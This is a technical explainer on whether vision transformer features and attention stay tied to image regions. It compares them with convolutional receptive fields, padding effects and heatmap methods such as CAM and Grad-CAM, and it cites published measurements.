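# Locality in vision transformers: whether features and attention stay tied to image regions without convolution

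## How vision transformers process images, and four meanings of "local"

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that divides an image into small squares and processes them with attention, which lets each square take in information from every other. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Many general-purpose vision models now use a ViT as their core feature extractor.

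A convolutional network, the older design, computes each feature from a bounded region of the image, so people can read its output as a map of the image. ViTs do not guarantee this correspondence, but people still often read their features and attention as maps to segment objects, estimate depth, or explain why a classifier chose a label. Whether this is justified depends on what they mean by "local", which can refer to at least four different properties.

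### From pixels to tokens

A common input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Cutting it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix, the same for every patch, maps those numbers to a vector of fixed length called a patch token. This step is the linear embedding. Every later layer updates the patch tokens.

Attention treats its input as an unordered set, so the network needs separate information about where each patch came from. The original ViT adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left it out, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test with five labelled examples per class. Numbering the patches in reading order worked as well as encoding rows and columns separately. The position embeddings hold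 no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but by the end, patches that are close together, or in the same row or column, have similar embeddings. More recent models often encode position differently. For example, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses rotary embeddings, which act inside the attention step according to the relative position of two patches.

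The sequence also includes a [CLS] token, which has no place in the image and starts as the same learned vector for every picture. Its final vector represents the whole image, and a classifier uses it to predict the label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens works about as well with a suitable learning rate. Some newer models, including DINOv3, add a few register tokens, which also have no place in the image. These hold global information, and the model discards them at the output. As Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out, most ViTs process all these tokens with the same weights, although the tokens have different roles.

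### Attention, heads and residual connections

Each layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much the first draws from the second. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key, the operation is

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV .$$

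The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and the output for token $i$ is the average of all values, weighted by those shares. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large products would push the softmax into a range where the gradients used for training almost vanish.

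This formula has no position term, so it applies in the same way to a neighbouring patch and to one in the far corner. Distance can affect the weights only through the position information in the queries and keys.

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and projects them back to the original length. The "Base" ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Because each head computes its own average, some can gather information from neighboring patches while others gather it from across the image. An attention map is the set of weights that one token, usually [CLS], gives to all patches, drawn over the image. Every head in every layer has its own map, so a paper that shows only one has selected it from many.

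After attention, a small two-layer network (an MLP) transforms each token separately. Both steps have a residual connection, a path that adds the step's input to its output:

$$z' = z+\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)),\qquad z_{\text{next}} = z'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')),$$

where LN is a normalisation of each token's scale. A layer therefore amends a token instead of replacing it, and an unbroken path of additions runs from a patch's own pixels to the token at the same position in the last layer. This favours a tie between token and patch without securing it, since what attention adds along the way may outweigh what was there at the start. Dosovitskiy and colleagues themselves counted only the MLP as local. By their account, two-dimensional structure enters the model by hand in just two places: the cutting into patches, and the stretching of position embeddings to fit images of a new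 size.

### Training with and without labels

In supervised training, people label each image, and training adjusts the weights until the classifier on the [CLS] token predicts the label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with 1.3 million images from ImageNet, 14 million from its superset ImageNet-21k, and 303 million from Google's internal JFT collection. Their ViTs scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them when trained on JFT. Later recipes, such as DeiT III, improved results from ImageNet with better augmentation and regularisation, and *PoseBench* (2026), a study of features from pretrained vision models, still counts supervised classification as a strong baseline. CLIP uses captions instead of labels and learns to match images with text. In both DeiT III and CLIP, the training loss applies only to the [CLS] token,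 so training shapes the patch tokens only through their effect on [CLS].

Self-supervised training takes its target from the images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives those plus several small ones. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Here too the loss is computed on [CLS]. Masked modelling instead hides some patches and trains the network to restore them, which gives patch tokens a target. In an early attempt, Dosovitskiy and colleagues corrupted half the patches and trained the network to predict the mean colour of each. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 4 points below that of supervised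 pre-training. DINOv3 combines an image-level loss like DINO's with a patch-level loss for restoring the features of hidden patches rather than their pixels.

### The four properties

Nearby attention means that the weights $A$ assign most of a patch's attention to patches close to it. Spatial correspondence means that the token vector at a position describes the image region at that position. Object-outlining attention means that the high weights in a single attention map cover an object and stop at its edges. Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on.

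Each has its own measurements. The literature on locality relies heavily on mean attention distance for the attention weights and centered kernel alignment for the vectors.

### Mean attention distance and attention entropy

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced mean attention distance as a counterpart to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given feature. It is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. They gave it in pixels. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, divide by the diagonal of the grid, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. They drop the [CLS] token, which has no position, and rescale each patch's remaining weights to sum to one. Write $\tilde A_{ij}$ for the rescaled weights and $p_i$ for the row and column of patch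 $i$ on a grid of $G$ by $G$ patches, $N_p=G^2$ in all. For one head and one image,

$$\delta(i,j)=\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,(G-1)},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\tilde A_{ij}\,\delta(i,j).$$

The score leaves open whether attention settles on one patch or spreads over many at a similar distance. Normalised attention entropy measures that spread:

$$\mathrm{Entropy}=-\frac{1}{N_p\ln N_p}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\tilde A_{ij}\ln \tilde A_{ij}.$$

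It is 0 when every patch attends to a single patch and 1 when every patch attends equally to all.

On an 8 by 8 grid, the diagonal is $7\sqrt2\approx 9.90$ patch widths, so two adjacent patches are $1/(7\sqrt2)\approx 0.101$ of the diagonal apart. A patch that gives 0.7 of its attention to itself and 0.3 to its direct neighbours scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.101 ≈ 0.03. Under uniform attention the score is about 0.418, because the average distance over all pairs of patches is about 4.14 patch widths.

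| Where the attention goes | Distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All to the patch itself | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to itself, 0.3 to one direct neighbour | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to itself, 0.3 split evenly over four direct neighbours | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Equal shares to all 64 patches, averaged over the grid | 0.42 | 1 |
| From a corner patch, all to the opposite corner | 1 | 0 |

A fully diffuse head thus scores about 0.42, not 1, so a head that a paper reports as moderately local at 0.4 scores almost the same as one with no locality. Even under uniform attention, the score varies with position, from 0.31 for each of the four central patches to 0.55 for a corner patch. The rescaling also hides attention to [CLS], so a patch that sends 95% of its attention there and the rest to its neighbours scores as strongly local.

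### Centered kernel alignment

Comparing two sets of features directly requires matching their units, and there is usually no sensible way to do that. The sets may differ in size, and information held in a single unit of one layer may be spread across hundreds of units in another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by comparing how the two sets arrange the same $n$ images. For each set of features, they compute how similar every image is to every other, which gives an $n$ by $n$ table. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables agree.

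Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of features, let $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$ be the similarity tables, and let $H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$ be the matrix that subtracts averages. Then

$$\bar K=HKH,\qquad \bar L=HLH,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\lVert\bar K\rVert_F\,\lVert\bar L\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator, divided by $(n-1)^2$, is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly the two tables depend on each other. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ already average zero, the whole expression shortens to $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2 / (\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F)$. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the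 two centred tables, with 1 for perfect agreement. With only one feature on each side it is the squared correlation.

Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to this uneven stretching. They proved that an index that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between any two full-rank sets of features with at least as many dimensions as examples.

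Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to test spatial correspondence. They took the token at one position across many images, computed its CKA with the input patch at every position, and checked where the score peaked. A peak at the token's own position means that images with similar patches there also have similar tokens there. The test only compares positions with each other, so a token can match its own patch better than any other and still consist mostly of information about the whole scene.

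### How the properties come apart

In the ViTs that Raghu and colleagues trained on JFT, every head in the highest layers attended across the whole image. Final tokens from the interior of the image still matched their own patch best, so they kept their spatial correspondence even though attention was not limited to nearby patches. This correspondence was weaker at the borders, where tokens also resembled other border patches, and much weaker in a ViT trained with average pooling instead of a [CLS] token. However, Siméoni and colleagues later reported that the patch features of their largest models grew less local over long training runs, until they added a loss to prevent this.

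The reverse can also happen, with short-range attention producing tokens that describe distant regions. If each patch in each layer attends only to its left-hand neighbour and the layer has no residual connection, the attention distance is 0.101 on the 8 by 8 grid, the minimum for attention to another patch. But after five layers, a token describes a region five patches away.

Correspondence between patch tokens and image locations also doesn't guarantee that attention follows object outlines. Caron and colleagues found that the last-layer [CLS] attention of a DINO model traces objects, and that supervised ViTs show this far less clearly. The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) repeats their figures: thresholded attention overlapped with hand-drawn object masks at 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised ViT, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The supervised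 models that passed the test of Raghu and colleagues were different models trained on different data, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, Raghu and colleagues measured the content of patch tokens, while Caron and colleagues measured the attention weights of [CLS].

A clean attention map may also misrepresent how the model produces its output. Reading [CLS] attention as an explanation assumes that the image-level output is a weighted average of local patch features, with attention as the weights. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. They examined the largest DINOv2 model (the predecessor of DINOv3) with register tokens, whose attention maps look clean. For one image, they compared the patches' contribution to the last attention layer's output with the layer's full output, which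 includes the registers' contribution. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost unrelated. They chose a stark example and say that the gap is not this wide for all images. In the smaller models, the two vectors agreed closely.

Conversely, a faithful heatmap may miss the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap lights up the water. To test for faithfulness one therefore has to interfere with the input. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out the 196 patches one at a time, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and follows the model's performance. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves,

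$$\text{Faithfulness}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}},$$

which is large when removing the highlighted patches does quick damage and removing the others does little. On ImageNet, heatmaps that combine the attention of all layers scored 0.27, against 0.38 for the paper's own method. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes another heatmap method, likewise reports faithfulness separately from localisation, the share of a heatmap that falls inside a box around the object. Localisation is a weak stand-in for faithfulness even where the model does rely on the object. *HiLRP* (2026) notes that the objects in its test images are large and centred, so almost any heatmap that peaks near the middle gets a good score.

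## How convolution ties each feature to an image region

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, over its input and computes one weighted sum at each position. The sums form a feature map, and a layer usually produces many of these maps, or channels, each with its own kernel. Two constraints define the layer. The usual names for them, as in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), are local connectivity (each output depends only on a small patch of the input) and weight sharing (the same kernel applies at every position). Along one axis, with input $x$ and a kernel of $2m+1$ weights $w$, the output is

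$$y[t]=\sum_{j=-m}^{m} w[j]\,x[t+j].$$

Local connectivity means that $y[t]$ cannot depend on anything more than $m$ pixels from $t$. Weight sharing makes the output follow the image. If the picture moves $d$ pixels, so that $x'[t]=x[t-d]$, then

$$y'[t]=\sum_{j=-m}^{m} w[j]\,x[t-d+j]=y[t-d],$$

and the feature map moves $d$ pixels too. This works because $w[j]$ is the same for every $t$. The property is known as translation equivariance. Since it holds for any weights, it is an inductive bias, an assumption that a network's design fixes before the network sees any data.

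Most networks also shrink their feature maps. A layer with stride $s$ keeps only every $s$-th position. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that, for both convolution and pooling, this breaks exact equivariance except for shifts by multiples of the stride. In an example from *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), keeping the larger number of each successive pair turns the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, … into 1, 3, 5, …. If the signal is first moved by one place, the result is 2, 4, 6, …, which is not a shifted copy of 1, 3, 5, …. A ResNet, the standard convolutional network with residual connections, halves its maps five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels can carry over exactly to the last layer.

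*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) summarises Azulay and Weiss's finding that even minor shifts of the input can change a network's output substantially. One fix, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the sampling grid with the most energy instead of always using the same one. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), such methods restore exact equivariance for whole-pixel shifts but not for fractional ones.

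### Receptive-field arithmetic

Each added layer widens the region that can influence a feature. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate its size by working backwards from the last layer. Let $r_l$ be the number of positions in the output of layer $l$, along one axis, that can influence one final feature, and let $k_l$ and $s_l$ be the layer's kernel size and stride. Then $r_L=1$ for the last layer, and

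$$r_{l-1}=s_l\,r_l+(k_l-s_l).$$

This is because $r_l$ neighbouring outputs come from kernels placed $s_l$ positions apart. The first and last kernels start $s_l(r_l-1)$ positions apart, and the last kernel covers another $k_l$ positions. The calculation below uses three layers with 3 by 3 kernels and strides 1, 2 and 1.

| Going back through | Calculation | Width of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, stride 1 | 1 × 1 + (3 − 1) | 3 |
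| Layer 2, stride 2 | 2 × 3 + (3 − 2) | 7 |
| Layer 1, stride 1 | 1 × 7 + (3 − 1) | 9 |

Each final feature depends on a field of 9 by 9 pixels. The centres of neighbouring fields are 2 pixels apart, which is the product of the strides. If every layer adds one pixel of padding on each side, the centres lie at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. The fields are much larger than the cells of the grid, so horizontal neighbours share seven of their nine columns.

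In networks with parallel paths, such as those created by residual connections, a feature's receptive field is the largest of the paths' receptive fields, provided that the paths have the same total stride and their fields have the same centres. Otherwise the feature combines image regions that are not aligned.

Araujo and colleagues list nominal fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16 (a plain stack of convolutions from 2014), 483 for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. All but the first exceed the usual input width of 224 pixels. In VGG-16, the final feature in the top-left corner can depend only on pixels in the first 122 rows and columns. In ResNet-50, the corresponding field runs from about pixel −239 to pixel 243, so it covers the whole image, as does the field of every other final feature. Local connectivity therefore excludes no pixels, and in this respect the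 last layer of a ResNet-50 no more guarantees locality than that of a ViT. The fields still have different centres, but this matters only if pixels near the centre influence the feature more.

### The effective receptive field

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much each pixel affects a feature by taking the derivative of the feature with respect to that pixel. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible. Central pixels usually have more influence because they reach the feature along many paths through the layers, while pixels at the edge of the nominal receptive field have very few.

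If all weights are equal, the influence of each pixel is proportional to its number of paths. For kernels two pixels wide and $n$ layers, those numbers are the binomial coefficients, which approach a Gaussian curve as $n$ grows. For kernels of width $k$ and stride 1, the standard deviation of the curve and the nominal width are

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},\qquad r_0=n(k-1)+1.$$

With 3 by 3 kernels, 20 layers give a nominal field 41 pixels wide and an effective field with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the nominal width is 161 pixels and the standard deviation is 7.3. Quadrupling the number of layers $n$ doubles the width of the effective field, so its share of the nominal width shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Luo and colleagues extended the argument to random weights and, with further simplifying assumptions, to networks with ReLUs, which set negative values to zero.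 In their simulations, the effective field grew as $n^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$. Skip connections shrink the effective field, and strides enlarge it.

Training widened the effective field in two ResNets studied by Luo and colleagues. The first, which segmented street scenes, had a nominal field of 505 pixels, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. The second classified images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its effective field also grew but did not fill the image, although its nominal field was 74 by 74. Convolutional architecture therefore strongly tends to concentrate the effective field around the centre, but how closely a late feature is tied to its region also depends on the learned weights.

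*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a later paper on medical image reconstruction, repeats that the nominal field greatly overestimates the effective one. *VisionHOPE* (2026) measures influence in a ResNet-50 at 512 by 512 pixels, averaged over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and again finds it concentrated in a limited area. However, the features came from the second processing block, well before the last layer, which has the largest nominal field.

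### What padding adds

A kernel at the edge of an image extends past it, and most networks fill the area outside with zeros. Features near the border then differ from features elsewhere even when the content is the same. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 by 5 convolution to tell whether an identical patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. The network ended in global max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each map and discards its location. It classified every image correctly, though without border effects it could only have guessed. Such a network can learn a filter whose response to the patch falls outside the map at one of the two locations.

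The effect reaches far into the image. When Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their images with black borders, a ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations at a border width of 128 pixels, while no pixel in a 224 by 224 image is more than 112 pixels from the edge. BagNet-33, a ResNet variant with a nominal field of 33 pixels, failed at long distances. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that VGG-16 encodes position much less well without zero padding, and Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concluded that networks cannot encode position without padding. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) finds a similar effect in networks that generate images, where zeros in a local patch give each pixel some information about its distance from the border.

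A feature can encode its position and still describe its own region, but problems arise when position changes the feature's response. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. When the input image was all zeros, the feature maps contained lines along the borders, which spread inwards in deeper layers. The detector gave a clearly visible light in the affected band a score of only 7%, but detected it again when the scene was moved up or down. Padding with mirrored image content instead of zeros largely removed the blind spot.

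Alsallakh and colleagues also found that at the standard input size of 224 pixels, the downsampling layers of ResNets and MobileNets use the padding only at the top and left. Retraining five such networks at 225 pixels, where the layers use the padding evenly on all sides, raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

### Class activation mapping

To explain a classification with a heatmap, one needs a second link, from the features to the class score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that this link is exact in networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of channel $k$ at a position of the last feature map, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Pooling replaces each channel with its average, and the linear layer adds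 up the weighted averages. Leaving out the constant bias, the score is

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{x,y}f_k(x,y)=\frac1Z\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

Both operations are linear, so they can be applied in either order with the same result. The map $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM), and each position in the last feature map contributes exactly $M_c(x,y)/Z$ to the score. Enlarging the map and laying it over the image also assumes that each position represents the pixels beneath it, which becomes less accurate as the effective receptive field widens.

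Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of three networks to fit this design, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 points. They then drew a box around the largest area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. The best network had a localisation error of 43% on ImageNet with five guesses per image, although it was trained without boxes. An unmodified GoogLeNet, whose last map has 7 by 7 positions instead of 14 by 14, classified more accurately but had a localisation error of 49%.

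### Grad-CAM and its inexact step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with other endings. Their method uses gradients in place of the classifier's weights:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)},\qquad L_c(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Each channel gets one weight, its gradient averaged over all positions, and the ReLU removes evidence against the class. The formula requires spatial maps in which each channel holds a meaningful visual pattern. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that transformers do not provide such maps.

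If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so averaging loses nothing and Grad-CAM matches CAM up to a constant factor and the ReLU. If a fully connected layer follows the feature map directly, each position has its own weight, and averaging discards the differences between them. Suppose one channel has the value 2 at two positions, and the classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The score is 2, all of it from the first position. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns 1 to both positions.

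*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed multiplying each value by its own gradient before summing over channels, which gives 2 and 0 in this example. The paper proved that the resulting map reproduces how the score is calculated in any network where a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. With several fully connected layers, the proof fails for both methods because the gradient is then only a local approximation to what the rest of the network computes.

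### Where convolutional heatmaps mislead

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering parts of the image and recording how the score changes. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than for the other methods they tested but low. The maps still helped them discover that a classifier trained to separate doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. Adding male nurses and female doctors to the training images raised its accuracy on a balanced test from 82% to 90%.

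A more direct test uses a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network with the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows in its last feature map fixed at zero. The bottom 24% of the image therefore had no influence on the output, yet the network classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, against 71.5% without this constraint. On composite images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part, Grad-CAM highlighted both. They scored each method by dividing the L2 norm of the heatmap's hidden part by that of the whole heatmap, which would give about 49% for a uniform heatmap. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7%, and six of the seven related methods scored between 19.9% and 51.7%.

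Only HiResCAM scored zero, but its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, including a wide band whose pixels could affect the network's output. The upper five rows of the feature map depend on pixels well below their own position, and enlarging the map doesn't account for this. HiResCAM corrects only the link from features to score, so the link from features to pixels is still imprecise.

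Measuring overlap with objects would not have revealed the error that Grad-CAM introduces by averaging. In a ResNet-34 variant, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than HiResCAM for overlap with hand-drawn object masks (31.8 against 29.1 out of 100), even though only HiResCAM matched the model's calculation. Averaging tends to produce larger, rounder highlights, which cover more of the object.

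Standard ResNets end in average pooling, so this error does not arise at their last layer, but their heatmaps can still be uninformative. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18 with added attention modules gave almost the same heatmap for every silicon wafer, with a blob in the upper-left corner whatever the defect. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) covers 90 states of three convolutional architectures, with accuracies from 10% to 80%, and finds no consistent trend between accuracy and faithfulness correlation, one of its measures of Grad-CAM's faithfulness. Results are also hard to compare across papers because they use different layers, thresholds and tests, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

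Even a heatmap that highlights the right place can be hard to interpret. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to rely on a marker planted in the images. Grad-CAM peaked at the marker in all test images that contained it, and at the same spot in 92% of those without it. The book considers this a success because the network still relies on that spot when the marker is absent. But someone who saw only the heatmap of an unmarked image would see a highlight over ordinary background and couldn't tell what the network had learned to detect there.

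## The view that transformers keep spatial correspondence by design

A ViT's patches, position embeddings and residual connections tie each token to one place in the image, even though no kernel confines a feature to one region. On this view, the architecture supplies most of the spatial correspondence, and training only needs to preserve it.

### Attention treats patches as a set

Suppose that someone cuts an image into patches and shuffles them. Let $P$ be the permutation matrix that puts the tokens in their new order. The queries, keys and values become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and attention gives

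$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQ\,(PK)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)PV = PAP^{\top}PV = P(AV).$$

The first step holds because the softmax is applied to each row separately and does not depend on the order of the entries in it. The second holds because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. The output is therefore the same vectors as before, in the new order. The MLP, the normalisation and the residual connections work on one token at a time, so the whole network shares this property, known as permutation equivariance. The [CLS] token averages over the same set of patches in either case, so without position information a classifier must give a photograph and its shuffled version the same score.

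If the patches are shuffled in a transformer with no position information, each output vector moves with the patch it started from. Each token therefore stays tied to the content of its patch, and the network loses only the location of that content. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) calls this property undesirable for images because the arrangement of the patches carries meaning.

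Removing the position embeddings nevertheless lowers accuracy only slightly. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained a Base ViT on ImageNet that reached 82.8% accuracy with learned position embeddings, 82.7% with fixed sinusoidal ones, and 81.2% with none. The 1.6-point gap between learned embeddings and none is even smaller than the 2.8-point gap that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured with five examples per class. Apparently, most ImageNet photographs are recognisable from their patches without information about the patches' order.

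Removing position embeddings does more harm when images are damaged. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes and then tested them on heavily compressed JPEGs. Models without position embeddings lost about 66% of their accuracy, models with learned or sinusoidal embeddings about 43%, and models with rotary embeddings about 30%. Mannes also trained models with position embeddings but reshuffled the patches at every training step, so that no embedding stood for a fixed place. These models were as fragile as those without embeddings.

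Mannes also measured the rank correlation between how similar two tokens are and how close their patches are. Untrained networks without position embeddings scored 0.57 to 0.64, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike. When Mannes shuffled the patches, the score of models without position embeddings fell to almost zero, while models with them kept much of their structure. A smooth-looking feature map is therefore weak evidence about the network, since much of the smoothness may come from the photograph.

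A network that has position information comes to depend on it. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) examined four Base ViTs with learned position embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few features. Of its 3,840 features, about 20 responded to position, most of them to a band of one or two rows or columns. In the three models with a classifier, Mannes and colleagues moved these features between patches of the same image without changing the pixels. Accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points more than when they swapped the features with those at the same position in another image. Nguyen and colleagues' network lost much less because it had learned to classify without positions from the start.

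Models with rotary embeddings do not store position in a comparable way, because every layer computes it again inside attention. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six of 12 layers, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. Rotations encode only the offset between two patches, so determining absolute position requires a reference point, which the edge of the image provides. After four layers, a linear classifier could identify the row or column of a border patch with 95% to 100% accuracy, but accuracy for interior patches was only 14% to 56%. Zero padding has a similar effect in convolutional networks.

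*Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) tries to do without any injected position signal. It adds an auxiliary predictor that must recover the patches' coordinates from the tokens during training and is discarded afterwards. The permutation argument implies that such a network can infer coordinates only from the patches' content.

### Residual connections before and after training

Position information is weak evidence of correspondence by design, because a token can encode its location and still describe something other than the image content there. Residual connections provide a stronger argument, which researchers can test on untrained networks.

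Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, took the central part of each layer's output and computed the absolute gradient with respect to every input pixel. They did this for a supervised ViT, a DINO model and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG, with trained and untrained weights. In the transformers, they measured each attention step twice, before and after the residual connection adds the token's earlier content. They summarised each gradient map $M$ as

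$$\frac{1}{M_{\max}}\int_0^R r\,E_r[M]\,dr,$$

where $E_r[M]$ is the average gradient at distance $r$ from the centre. Up to a constant, this is the total influence of all pixels divided by the influence of the strongest one, so it works like an area.

In the untrained ViT, the gradient was concentrated on the token's own patch after the residual connection, but spread almost evenly over the rest of the image before it. A simplified first layer shows why. Random queries and keys don't systematically favor any patch, so each of the 196 patches receives about 1/196 of the attention. If the values equal the tokens, the attention output contains 1/196 of every patch, and the area is 196 patches. The residual connection adds one full copy of the token's own patch, which raises that patch's share to 197/196 and leaves the others at 1/196. Dividing the new total of 2 by 197/196 gives an area of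 about two patches.

The same example shows a limit of the measure. A gradient map can peak sharply at a token's own patch even when a good deal of the information comes from elsewhere. Here, the token's own patch has 197 times the influence of any other, but the other 195 together account for almost half of the total.

Training made the attention path more local. In both the supervised ViT and DINO, the gradient before the residual connection became concentrated around the centre, and the receptive fields' overall growth from layer to layer became more like that of the convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues conclude that ViTs have an inherent bias towards locality, which training strengthens. They acknowledge that the attention and residual paths are hard to separate fully. The input to a late attention step has already passed through many residual connections, so the step's gradient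 can look local partly because its input tokens are local.

Raghu and colleagues had made a similar comparison in trained ViTs with 32-pixel patches. The later attention steps drew on the whole image, and a token's own patch stood out clearly only after the residual connection added the earlier content. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, since attention can become narrower than in an untrained network and still cover most of the image.

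Raghu and colleagues compared the contribution of the residual connection with that of the attention and MLP steps by dividing the length of the vector on the connection by the length of the vector each step adds to it. The ratios were much higher in a ViT than in a ResNet-50. In the first half of the ViT, the [CLS] token passed through nearly unchanged while the attention and MLP steps altered the patch tokens considerably. The pattern reversed in the second half, where the [CLS] token changed rapidly and the patch tokens were stable.

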